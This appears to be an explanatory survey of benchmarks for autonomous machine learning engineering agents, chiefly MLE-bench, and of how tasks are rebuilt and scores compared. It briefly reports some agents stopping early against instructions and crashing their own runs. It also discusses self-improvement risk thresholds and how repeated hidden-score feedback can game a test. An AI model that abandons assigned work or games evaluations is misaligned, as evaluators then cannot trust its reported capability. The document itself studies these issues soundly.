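# Benchmarks for autonomous machine learning engineering agents: fixed leaderboards and adaptive construction

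## What these benchmarks test and what a run looks like

Machine learning engineering is the work of building programs that learn from examples. An engineer prepares a dataset, picks a type of model, trains it, and checks its predictions on examples not used in training. An autonomous machine learning engineering agent does this work without human help. It consists of a language model and a program that lets the model write and run code over many steps. Benchmarks for these agents are collections of tasks, each with a written description, a dataset, a time limit and a scoring rule.

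Many of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. In a competition to diagnose skin lesions, for example, entrants download training data, which are photographs labelled with diagnoses, and test data, which are more photographs without labels. Entrants train a model on the training data, run it on the test data and upload the predictions, which Kaggle scores against answers it keeps hidden.

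Entrants also need a way to judge their own work before they submit it. They usually hold back part of the training data, called the validation data, train on the rest, and measure the model's performance on the part they held back. Performance on the examples used for training would be a poor guide, because a model can memorise them. But an engineer who tries a hundred variants and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly picked the variant that happened to suit those validation examples. Only test answers that played no part in any of these choices can be used to measure performance fairly.

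Kaggle splits a competition's test data between a public and a private leaderboard. During the competition, entrants can often submit up to five times a day and see their score on the public leaderboard. Kaggle reveals the private leaderboard at the end and uses it to decide the final ranking and award bronze, silver and gold medals to top entries. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) found that Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, so it compares agents with the private one.

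### One run from start to finish

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks that an agent can attempt offline. In the original experiments, each run lasted at most 24 hours in an isolated computing environment with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one graphics processor (GPU). The instructions direct the agent to a description file and a data folder. The agent must train a model, run it on the test data and save the predictions as a table at a fixed location. It may not label the test examples by hand or look at other people's solutions. A checking tool reports whether the table's format is valid but gives no score, so the agent, unlike a Kaggle entrant, has no leaderboard and can estimate its performance only from its own validation data.

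A small example comes from a later benchmark, TAM Bench. *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2025) prints the program that one agent wrote for a speech recognition competition. The task is to sort one-second audio clips into twelve classes: ten command words such as "yes" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". The program reduces each labelled clip to sixteen numbers, including its loudness and a few of its frequencies, and cuts up recordings of background noise to make extra examples of silence. It then sets aside a tenth of the labelled clips as validation data, trains a standard classifier (a random forest of 100 decision trees) on the rest, and prints the validation accuracy. Finally, it predicts a label for each of the more than 150,000 test clips. The program is a complete but crude solution that makes a single attempt and no improvements.

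Stronger agents spend most of a run improving an early design. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, saved snapshots of an agent's code during a competition to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails. The agent settled on a two-stage design within the first 17 of 80 snapshots. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a search then finds the most similar known whales, with a small classifier to flag whales not in the training data. The agent kept this design for the other 63 snapshots and changed its parts, trying other networks, larger images, new thresholds and combinations of models. At one point its validation score was 0.663, and it noted that perfect detection of new whales would have raised the score to 0.722. It decided to work on the first stage before returning to the classifier.

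The gains at this stage can be tiny. In a competition on tweet sentiment, the same agent divided its training data into five parts and used each in turn for validation. A further round of training raised the average score from 0.7199 to 0.7212. The score rose on four of the five parts and fell slightly on the other. The agent registered the result as its fifth submission.

When the run ends, the benchmark's code grades the predictions against the hidden answers and calculates where the score would have placed on the private leaderboard. Kaggle never released the original test answers for most competitions, so the hidden answers come from a new split of the public training data. The main metric for MLE-bench is the any-medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal.

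In 2024, GPT-4o, working through a harness called AIDE, produced a valid submission in only 54.9% of attempts, and OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 82.8%. Chan and colleagues read the logs and found that some agents ended their own runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk, some stopped within minutes despite instructions to use the full day, and some never used the checking tool. When they gave GPT-4o a second GPU, they found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

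Agents do better with more time, but with diminishing returns. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts when given 24 hours and 11.8% when given 100 hours. In the 2026 experiments of Brilliantov and colleagues, quality rose quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after five to ten, with occasional jumps later. Long runs are also expensive. One attempt at each of the 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, and results vary enough by chance that evaluators need several independent repetitions (seeds). Brilliantov and colleagues put the cost of a single 24-hour run of their agent at about $12 for the language model and $24 to $85 for the hardware.

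### Backbone model and harness

Each of these results comes from a backbone model and a harness working together. The backbone model is the language model inside the agent, such as GPT-4o. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and search. AIDE, for example, is a harness that searches a tree of candidate programs. It has the model write a program, runs it, records the validation score, and prompts the model to repair or improve an earlier attempt, repeating this until time runs out. Other harnesses give the model general tools for reading files and running commands and let it decide how to proceed.

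Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three harnesses and measured an any-medal rate of 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which came from an earlier benchmark. Changing only the program around the model made a tenfold difference. For some years, developers responded by building increasingly elaborate harnesses, with teams of specialised agents and separate memory systems.

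By 2026 that effort no longer improved results for the best models. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four such harnesses with a plain session, in which the model has a command line and a few simple tools, using the same model, hardware and time limit for each. On 30 MLE-bench tasks with the open-weight model GLM 5.2, the plain session reached an any-medal rate of 62.5%, and the best of the elaborate harnesses reached 47.1%. A model that could inspect the data and test its code did much better than one that could only reply with a finished script and see an error message if it failed. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, a tree-search harness beat the plain session on average leaderboard position. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that recent training on coding tasks has taught strong models to do what harnesses used to do for them. They built the plain agent themselves, which could have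 biased the comparison in its favor, though they repaired faults in the rival harnesses and tested other settings for some of them.

### From MLAgentBench to the benchmarks of 2026

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) defined the task in its modern form, as building a high-performing model from a task description and a dataset. The conference version of its benchmark, MLAgentBench (Huang, Vora and colleagues, *MLAgentBench*, 2024), had 13 tasks, ranging from improving a classifier of small images to BabyLM, a research problem about training language models on little text. Each task came with a simple working solution, and an agent succeeded if it improved on that solution by at least 10%.

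MLE-bench removed the starting solution and replaced the 10% rule with a comparison against human competitors. Its builders prepared each competition by hand. DSBench, a Kaggle-based benchmark from about the same time, used a template to automate the preparation and left out every competition whose data did not fit. The best agent of October 2024, o1-preview with AIDE, had an any-medal rate of 16.9% on MLE-bench. *MLExpert* (2026) reports rates of up to 77.3% on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions that OpenAI's engineers rated least complex. Because this subset is easier, comparing the two rates overstates the progress. Brilliantov and colleagues report 62.5% on 30 tasks, which is better evidence of progress because only five of the tasks come from the Lite set, although they repaired four faulty tasks first.

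Later benchmarks moved from competition problems towards research. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) has seven research competitions that call for new methods, and the best agent tested closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entrants. *SEAR* (2026), a robotics paper that surveys the field, describes RE-Bench, where agents improve existing machine learning systems within a time budget, and PaperBench, where they replicate whole AI papers from scratch. In PostTrainBench (2026), an agent must turn a raw language model into a more useful one.

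*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve earlier benchmarks, eight of them from 2026. The paper finds that MLE-bench gives agents real freedom of design but covers little of the work of developing an AI system. Its own six tasks cover that work from end to end. In one, the agent has twelve hours and four GPUs to design and train a language model from scratch, and the result is compared with a model trained on the same hardware using a published, human-designed recipe. Among eleven agents, Claude Opus 5.5 with the Claude Code harness matched or beat the human-built reference on all six tasks.

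### Why AI laboratories run these tests

Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench out of concern that agents able to improve their own training code might advance the leading models faster than people can understand the consequences. They proposed the benchmark as a measure for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Such safety policies tie safeguards to levels of capability, so a company needs tests to decide which level a new model has reached.

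OpenAI put the proposal into practice. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas of severe risk, including AI self-improvement. The *GPT-5.2 System Card*, a safety report from December 2025, lists MLE-bench, PaperBench and two other tests under AI self-improvement, and the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* uses 30 of the MLE-bench competitions. By July 2026, OpenAI had revised the whole suite. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes five tests. Four concern AI research directly, such as finding bugs in OpenAI's own past experiments or speeding up the training of a small language model. The fifth, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 problems, combining the most informative of the original competitions with new problems from 2025 and 2026.

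OpenAI concluded that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, judged that the strongest of them would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and it relied partly on evidence other than test scores. A medal rate is one input to such a judgement and cannot settle it. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post of May 2026 on the forum LessWrong, presses a related point. The framework's top threshold, "Critical", refers to a fivefold acceleration of progress sustained for several months, and the post objects that OpenAI has not defined how to measure it. No medal rate converts into a speed of research, so MLE-bench cannot fill that hole. (The post also complained that no outsiders had assessed self-improvement in the previous model, GPT-5.5. METR's review of GPT-5.6 answers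 that complaint.)

OpenAI is also pursuing the capability it tests for. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Four meanings of "adaptive"

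The original MLE-bench is a fixed benchmark, with the same tasks, data and scoring rules since its release. Chan and colleagues already suggested regular updates with new competitions, because models may have seen the old ones in training. Researchers now describe a range of alternatives as "adaptive", and the word can mean four different things:

- **Adding new tasks over time.** The maintainers bring in recent competitions, as OpenAI did for MLE-Bench Revised.
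- **Extending coverage to new domains.** The maintainers look for subjects or types of data that the benchmark lacks and add tasks to fill the gaps.
- **Generating tasks.** A program, usually itself an agent, writes tasks that did not exist before.
- **Adjusting difficulty to the agent tested.** The tasks become harder or easier depending on how well agents do on them, much as some computerised exams pick the next question according to the last answer.

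Adding tasks every year affects only comparisons between scores from different years, because two agents tested in the same month still face the same set. If the benchmark instead adjusts difficulty to each agent, two agents tested on the same day may face different tasks, so their raw scores no longer show which is better.

TAM Bench, whose paper has "adaptive" in its title, adds tasks over time and extends coverage to new domains. Jia and colleagues use a web agent, a program that operates a browser, to collect competitions from Kaggle and similar sites, with a focus on neglected areas such as e-commerce and bioinformatics. TAM Bench does not generate tasks or adjust their difficulty to the agent. People designed all the competitions, and each task's rating of easy, medium or hard comes from the human leaderboard and is the same for every agent.

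*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes AutoBenchmark, a system that generates tasks and adjusts their difficulty. A research agent decides which capability to measure and writes the instructions, the software environment, a reference solution and grading criteria that a machine can check. Other agents attempt the task, and their scores show whether it is too easy. The paper acknowledges the risk that tasks tuned against a fixed group of agents will be hard only for those models.

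## How a past competition becomes an offline test

MLE-bench takes all its tasks from past Kaggle competitions and adapts each one to run without Kaggle. This requires substitutes for the secret test answers, the scoring program and the live leaderboard, and the value of an MLE-bench medal depends on those substitutes.

### Choosing the competitions

Chan and colleagues began with the 5,673 completed competitions listed in Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about Kaggle. They dropped the community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, leaving 586. Engineers screened these by hand and kept 75, with at least two people checking each one. They set aside seven more so that developers can tune their agents without using the 75 used for scoring.

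A competition qualified only if winning a medal required skills that machine learning engineers use today and the description was complete enough to solve the problem without reading the discussion forum. The answer also had to fit in a single table, the engineers selecting the competitions had to be able to compute the score on their own machines, and the data licence had to permit the use. The engineers avoided datasets that are popular outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, to reduce the chance that models had already seen them in training.

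The most important criterion for scoring is that the training and test data had to come from the same distribution. For example, the test scans could not come from a different hospital than the training scans. If the distributions differed, a new test set made from the old training data would not be credible.

The engineers also estimated how long an experienced colleague would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They rated 22 competitions low in complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten). OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity competitions, but did slightly better at high complexity (10.0%) than at medium (8.8%). A medal requires much more than a sensible solution, and it also depends on how good the other entrants were.

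### Rebuilding the test set

MLE-bench uses the original test answers for the few competitions where they are public. For the others, it holds out part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. An agent therefore typically trains on 90% of the data that human entrants had.

A flat 10% would not suit every dataset. In a competition on New York taxi fares, it would have produced a test set of more than five million trips, where the original had 9,914. These examples give an idea of the variety:

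| Competition | Original training data | Original test data | Test data in MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases (2020) | 1,821 photographs | 1,821 photographs | 10% of the training photographs |
| New York taxi fares | 55,423,848 trips | 9,914 trips | 9,914 of the training trips |
| H&M fashion purchases | 733 days of sales | the following 7 days | the last 7 days of the training period |
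| Lung disease progression | 176 patients | about 170 patients | 10% of the training patients |
| Ink on ancient scrolls | 3 samples | 2 samples | 1 of the training samples |
| Toxic comments | 159,571 comments | 153,164 comments | the original test set |

The fashion task is to forecast purchases, so the test week has to come after the training data. In the lung competition, the split puts all of a patient's data in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a model could do well by recognising patients from the training set, which would not help with new patients.

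Rebuilding usually leaves a smaller test set as well as less training data. In a competition to tell icebergs from ships in radar images, the original test set had about 8,400 images and the rebuilt one has 321. Small test sets make scores noisier, and the gaps between medals can be very narrow. *MLZero* (2025), a paper on a multi-agent system for machine learning, reports that in the MLE-bench competition on leaf diseases, bronze starts at 0.9736 and gold at 0.9784. The rebuilt test set for that competition has about 180 photographs, so chance differences in which photographs it includes can probably move a score by more than the gap between bronze and gold.

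### Grading without a live leaderboard

Chan and colleagues wrote a new grading program for each competition, following the metric in its description. MLE-bench compares the resulting scores with copies of the private leaderboards saved between May and August 2024. Because these copies never change, agents compete only with past entrants, and any number of agents can win gold in the same competition. MLE-bench also applies Kaggle's medal rules to competitions that awarded no medals at the time.

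The agent can check its submission's format on a validation server as often as it likes, but it never sees a score. If it did, it could submit hundreds of variants and keep the one that did best on the hidden answers, which would turn the test data into a second validation set.

Some researchers change this rule. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of managing an agent's memory on ten MLE-bench competitions. The agent made 100 attempts at each competition, received its score on the hidden test set after every attempt, and was credited with its best score. This is a reasonable way to compare memory designs under equal conditions, but the scores are not comparable with those of agents that had to choose a final submission using their own validation data.

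MLE-bench still depends on Kaggle for its data, so it can lose tasks even if its maintainers change nothing. It supplies the scripts that divide and grade the datasets, but users download the datasets themselves through a Kaggle account. A version of MLE-bench in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, has skipped two competitions since February 2026 because they were no longer available. One involves detecting whale calls and the other detecting insults in online comments.

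### Budget and cost

The standard 24-hour run uses one Nvidia A10, a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The maintainers recommend running at least three seeds and reporting the average any-medal rate with its standard error, which estimates how much that average varies by chance. They allow other time limits and hardware, but ask developers to report any such changes.

One pass through the 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, so running three seeds takes up to 5,400. In a single pass, o1-preview also processed 127.5 million input tokens (words or parts of words) and generated 15 million output tokens. The datasets total 3.3 terabytes and take about two days to download and prepare.

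Chan and colleagues suggest that anyone without the resources for the full benchmark run only MLE-bench Lite. Running its 22 competitions once takes at most 528 GPU-hours, and the data takes up 158 GB.

Developers also choose different machines. Brilliantov and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on an A100 with 80 GB of memory, more than three times as much as the A10, but with 12 processor cores instead of 36. Their medal rates were therefore obtained on different hardware from the 2024 rates, as well as with a different model and harness.

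### The experiments of 2024

In the comparison of harnesses, GPT-4o won far more medals with AIDE than with OpenHands or MLAB. Valid submission rates explain little of this gap because they were much closer, at 54.9% with AIDE, 52.0% with OpenHands and 44.3% with MLAB.

AIDE's persistence probably explains more. It kept prompting the model until time ran out or it reached a maximum number of attempts, while the agents that stopped within minutes were using the other two harnesses. MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window. AIDE's makers designed it for Kaggle-style problems, while the other two were general-purpose tools. Chan and colleagues had to repair obvious faults in all three before comparing them.

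AIDE also has a rule for choosing which earlier program to improve next, but later work suggests that such rules matter less. Brilliantov and colleagues tested four such rules with a strong 2026 model that could run its own code. The largest average gap between any two was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, which was small enough to be due to chance.

Next, Chan and colleagues kept AIDE and changed the model. The any-medal rate was 16.9% for o1-preview, 8.7% for GPT-4o, 7.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. All four are now far behind the best models, so these figures are useful mainly as a baseline for measuring progress.

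In the 100-hour runs with GPT-4o, AIDE's preferred solution was saved every hour and graded afterwards. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. The medal count sometimes fell from one hour to the next because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning solution with one it wrongly rated higher.

Changing the hardware had little effect on GPT-4o. Its any-medal rate was 9.1% with no graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the standard errors of 0.5 to 2.0 points are large enough to account for the differences. Graphics processors greatly speed up the training of neural networks, so an engineer who used one well should have benefited. The result is better evidence about GPT-4o, which seems not to have used the second processor at all, than about the value of hardware. It is no reason to expect a 2026 agent to do as well on a cheaper machine.

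### Comparing agents with human entrants

On average, o1-preview earned seven gold medals per pass through the 75 competitions. Kaggle requires five for Grandmaster, its highest rank. Chan and colleagues note this but caution that the agent and the human entrants worked under different conditions.

Some of the differences favour the agent, which can use methods and software that did not exist when the competition took place. In 2024, the agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with later ones. Access to newer tools could partly explain this, but the later competitions are also often harder, so the results do not show how much the tools contributed.

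Other differences favour the human entrants. They often had weeks or months, while the agent has a day. They could learn from the public leaderboard, and in most competitions they had more training data.

For most competitions, the test set is also not the one that produced the human scores. Chan and colleagues expect scores on the rebuilt test sets to be comparable to the human scores, "especially on average". Averaging over 75 competitions cancels small chance differences in difficulty, but it would not cancel a general tendency for the rebuilt test sets to be easier. In a 2025 conference talk, Chan and colleagues said more bluntly that comparisons with the human baselines were "not apples-to-apples".

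### The sample-submission check

Chan and colleagues tested whether the original and rebuilt test sets were alike by checking that a competition's sample submission scored about the same on both. Kaggle competitions include this file to show entrants the required format, and it has placeholder values where the predictions should go.

The placeholders are often the same in every row. In a competition on harmful brain activity, MLE-bench's sample file gives each of six patterns a probability of one sixth for every recording. In a competition on the magnetic interaction between atoms, the sample file predicts 0.0 for every pair. Such a file doesn't use the recordings or the molecules, so its score cannot depend on how hard they are to interpret.

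With many metrics this follows directly from the formula. Suppose the score is an average penalty over the test examples, where *x* is an example, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct answer. A trained model *f* has the score

average of penalty(*f*(*x*), *y*),

and a file that predicts the constant *c* everywhere has the score

average of penalty(*c*, *y*).

The second expression does not contain *x*, so the constant file gets the same score on any two test sets with the same mix of answers, whatever the photographs look like.

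Two hypothetical sets each contain 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, 100 of which are melanomas. In the first, the melanomas are textbook cases. In the second, many are at an early stage and look like ordinary moles. The metric is log loss, which penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A file that gives every lesion a 10% chance of being a melanoma scores 0.325 on both sets. A good diagnostic model would do much worse on the second set than on the first.

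The check is even weaker with other metrics. Many competitions use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for two classes is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If every prediction is the same, every comparison is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5, even if the class proportions have changed.

Tam and colleagues calculated the score of a "do-nothing" submission for each of their ten competitions. The score is 0.5 in the five that use AUC and 0 in a sixth that uses a correlation, and a constant file would get the same scores on almost any test set. In the iceberg competition, which uses log loss, the do-nothing score is 0.693 and gold starts at 0.114. A file that gives every image a 50% chance of being an iceberg scores 0.693 on any test set, because the penalty is the same whichever answer is correct. Getting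 that score on both the original and offline test sets would not confirm that icebergs are equally common in both, and it would be no evidence that a model good enough for gold on one would be good enough on the other.

Chan and colleagues also graded "gold submissions", which in MLE-bench's code are files of correct answers. Such a file earns a perfect score on any test set, so its score doesn't show how hard the test set is. The two checks are still useful because they can expose a faulty grading program and, with some metrics, a change in the mix of answers.

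Test sets that seem equivalent can differ a good deal in difficulty. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images. They drew on the same sources as the original builders, followed the same labelling instructions and matched the proportions of the classes. A constant guess would have scored about the same on the old and new sets, but the accuracy of trained models fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues traced the drop to slightly harder images, and could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by selecting the easiest images from their pool.

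Drops that large are less likely in MLE-bench, since its builders divided existing datasets and did not collect new images. But the medal cut-offs are so close together that a much smaller shift would matter. In a competition to detect cancer in tissue images, *MLZero* lists bronze at 0.9738 and gold at 0.9835, so a rebuilt test set that raised scores by 0.01 would turn a bronze into a gold. (The cut-offs for toxic comments are closer still, but MLE-bench uses the original test set there, so the problem does not arise.)

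Comparisons between agents are more reliable than medal counts. Recht and colleagues found that the models kept almost the same order on the new test sets, even though all of them scored lower. If the same is true of MLE-bench's rebuilt test sets, they can still show which of two agents is better, even if they give inaccurate estimates of how many medals either would have won on Kaggle.

A stronger check is possible wherever Kaggle still grades late entries. The maintainers could train one competent model on the reduced training data, submit its predictions for the original test set to Kaggle, and grade its predictions for the rebuilt test set with their own program. Any difference between the two scores beyond chance would show how much easier or harder the rebuilt test set is for a trained model.

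## How a run is turned into a score

Grading a submission gives one number on the competition's metric, such as an AUC of 0.91. A benchmark has to combine dozens of these numbers, which are on different scales. In the New York taxi competition, the metric is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical error of a predicted fare in dollars, and lower is better. The average of a $3 error and an AUC of 0.91 is meaningless, and it would change if the organisers had recorded fares in cents. The problem is especially severe in *NatureBench* (2026), which has 90 tasks from papers in *Nature Methods*, *Nature Machine Intelligence* and related journals, and 81 different main metrics.

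Averaging scores across competitions can mislead even when they use the same metric. An AUC of 0.96 would not earn a medal in the MLE-bench competition on leaf diseases, where bronze starts at 0.9736, but it might be higher than every human entrant's score in a competition with noisier data. Chan and colleagues report raw scores but consider them useful mainly for tracking progress on a single competition.

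Benchmarks convert raw scores to a common scale before averaging them. They do this by comparing each score with the scores of human entrants, a fixed reference such as a simple baseline program, or the scores of other agents. Whether a run counts as excellent or as a failure can depend on which comparison is used.

### One run on several scales

Suppose 2,000 teams entered a competition scored by AUC. A baseline program scored 0.85, the median team scored 0.88, gold medals started at 0.92, and the winner scored 0.925. An agent then scores 0.91, which would have placed it 150th.

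| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | the file has the required format | yes |
| Above the human median | 0.91 is more than 0.88 | yes |
| Medal | 150th is in the top 200 but not the top 100 | bronze |
| Share of teams beaten | 1 − 150/2,000 | 92.5% |
| Relative gain over the baseline | (0.91 − 0.85)/0.85 | 7.1% |
| At least 10% better than the baseline | needs 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935 | fail |
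| Share of the gap to the winner closed | (0.91 − 0.85)/(0.925 − 0.85) | 80% |
| Relative distance from the best known result | (0.91 − 0.925)/0.925 | −1.6% |

The agent beat more than 90% of teams and closed most of the gap to the winner, but it failed the 10% test. Every human entrant failed it too, because the test requires an AUC of 0.935 and the winner reached 0.925.

### Medals and percentiles

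MLE-bench awards medals by Kaggle's rules, under which the thresholds depend on the number of teams:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

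In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 win gold. A high any-medal rate is very hard to reach. According to Chan and colleagues, only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

A bronze medal requires beating about 60% of the teams in a competition with 100 teams and 90% in one with 2,000. The thresholds vary with the number of teams and are meant to make a medal reflect a similar level of achievement in every competition. This works only if large competitions attract a higher proportion of weak teams.

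The any-medal rate also discards most of the information in a leaderboard position. In the example above, first and 200th place count the same, while 201st place is treated like a run that produced nothing. The rate also hides the mix of medals. In the 2024 results, OpenAI's o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. Gold covers the fewest places, so an agent whose results were spread evenly over the medal places would have won mostly bronze. The agent could have won so many golds because newer methods let it beat every human entrant in some competitions, or because a few rebuilt test sets are easier than the originals.

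A percentile, the share of human entries that score worse than the agent, has no such cliff. Brilliantov and colleagues report it alongside the any-medal rate, and the two can give different impressions of the same change. On 14 MLE-bench tasks, they encouraged their plain agent to delegate work to sub-agents. Its average percentile fell from 66.5 to 63.6, a small drop, while its any-medal rate fell from 55.7% to 45.2%. When many runs finish close to the bronze threshold, a slight change in quality moves a lot of them across it. (The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so chance could explain some or all of the difference.)

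A percentile depends heavily on who entered the competition. AIDE's developers reported in 2024 that it beat more than half of human competitors on their own selection of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at that time would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions, and concluded that the MLE-bench selection was harder. A percentile also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are. When hundreds of teams have nearly identical scores, an improvement too small to matter in practice can lift an agent by hundreds of places.

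Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, use a version of the percentile called HumanRank. MLE-Dojo is a collection of more than 200 Kaggle competitions for training and testing agents, 50 of them reserved for testing. If a submission would place at position *p* among *N* entries, its score is

1 − *p*/*N*.

MLE-Dojo calculates the percentage of entrants ranked below the agent on the public and private leaderboards separately, then averages the two. An agent that placed 150th on the private leaderboard and 250th on the public one, out of 2,000 on each, would score 90%. Including the public leaderboard is questionable because some human entrants overfit to it.

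Averages of HumanRank can combine very different results. Across the eight models that Qiang and colleagues tested, the mean was 100% in one competition on tabular data and less than 0.1% in the taxi fare competition. A mean of 100% implies that all eight, including the weak GPT-4o mini, placed above every human entrant. The rebuilt test set probably explains this better than the models' skill does, and Qiang and colleagues warn that their data split may have biased these figures. An overall average still gives such a competition the same weight as any other.

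### Improvement over a reference score

A benchmark that has no human leaderboard, or is designed not to depend on one, can measure improvement over a reference score. Most MLAgentBench tasks come with a simple solution, which serves as the reference for the benchmark's 10% test. In the original version, Huang and colleagues applied the test to the final state of each run, so an agent that found a good model and then made it worse before the end would fail.

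The 2024 published version reports an average success rate of 37.5% for the best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus. Its rates on individual tasks ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because the required 10% improvement is harder to achieve when the baseline solution is already good. If a metric cannot exceed 1, no agent can pass once the baseline is above 0.909.

The 10% test also depends on how the organisers define the metric. In the worked example, AUC rises from 0.85 to 0.91, an improvement of 7.1%. If the organisers had used one minus the AUC as an error rate, the same run would have reduced the error from 0.15 to 0.09, a 40% improvement, and would have passed easily.

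Huang and colleagues also report the average improvement, which distinguishes a run that barely passes from one that doubles the baseline. When the task was to predict the subjects of scientific papers, their GPT-4 agent succeeded in almost 90% of runs and improved the score by 48% on average.

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, make this kind of average their main measure. They trained a small language model with 7 billion parameters to do machine learning engineering, and tested it on 13 tasks. They define the gain on each task as

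± (mean score over 8 runs − initial score) / initial score,

with the sign chosen so that a positive number is an improvement. Their agent's gain was 72.9% in a competition to identify whales and 0.01% in one on toxic comments, with an average of 16.4% over all tasks. The whales and a competition on cleaning up scanned documents together contributed 59% of that average.

DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger, scored 13.1% at best, using a harness called ML-Master. Without the whale and document tasks, the small model's two best, DeepSeek-R1 would lead by 11.2% to 8.0%. Excluding those tasks is unfair to the small model, but a count of wins also shows a closer contest than the averages do, with the small model ahead on seven of the 13 tasks and DeepSeek-R1 on six. The average is evidence that training helped the small model a great deal, since the same model gained at most 1.4%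 without it, but it is weak evidence that the trained model is better than DeepSeek-R1.

Large losses distort an average gain even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using AIDE, had an average gain of 11.4% over the 13 tasks. On a leaf classification task, its score was 84% worse than the initial score, with a spread across runs of more than 200 percentage points. Without that task, its average gain would have been 19.3%.

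A second reference point makes the scale less arbitrary. *MLRC-Bench* sets the baseline solution at 0 and the top human entry at 100:

100 × (agent's score − baseline score) / (top human score − baseline score).

This measure gives the same result whether the metric is an AUC or an error rate, and whether fares are in dollars or cents. In the worked example, the result is 80% either way. But it depends on the gap between the top human score and the baseline. If the top human had scored 0.86 and the baseline 0.85, a gain of 0.02 over the baseline would count as 200% and a loss of 0.02 as −200%.

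In the published results, a single task can strongly affect an agent's average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best or joint best agent on four of the seven research competitions, but had the lowest average, at −5.2%. It scored −94.7% on machine unlearning, which requires removing the influence of some training data from a model while preserving the rest of its knowledge. On the other six competitions, it averaged 9.7%, almost the same as the 9.9% of the overall leader, an experimental version of Gemini. Some graded scores are clipped to a fixed range, which would limit the effect of such a failure. The leader's overall average of 9.3% depends heavily on rainfall prediction, where it closed 43.1% of the gap. It closed no more than 13% on any other task.

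NatureBench compares agents with published research. Each task is based on a paper, but the agent receives only the data and a description of the problem, without the paper's method. The benchmark calculates the relative gap

*g* = ± (agent's score − published score) / |published score|,

again with the sign chosen so that higher is better, and averages it if the task has several datasets. An agent matches the published result if *g* is at least 0 and surpasses it if *g* is more than 0.1. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the twelve models tested, matched the published result on 47.8% of tasks and surpassed it on 17.8%.

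These rates are easier to interpret than the average gap. For Claude Opus 4.7, the median gap was −0.007, so the model typically came within 1% of the published result, but the mean was −4.54. When the metric is an error, the gap has a maximum of 1, for an error of zero, but no minimum. An agent with 20 times the published error has a gap of −19, enough to cancel small successes on dozens of other tasks. *NatureBench* therefore uses the two rates as its primary measures and the median as a supplement.

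The threshold of 0.1 has the same ceiling problem as the 10% test. If the published AUC is 0.925, an agent would need 1.0175 to surpass it, but AUC cannot exceed 1. An agent therefore cannot reach a rate of 100% if any task has a published score that high on a bounded metric, and failing to surpass such a score is weak evidence about the agent's ability.

Brilliantov and colleagues later reported higher rates on the same benchmark, but comparing them with the earlier 17.8% would not show how much agents had improved. Their plain agent with the model Kimi K3 surpassed the published result on 26.7% of tasks, and a more elaborate harness with the same model did so on 27.1%. However, they used 40 of the 90 tasks, different hardware and the submission with the best hidden score.

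### Comparing agents with one another

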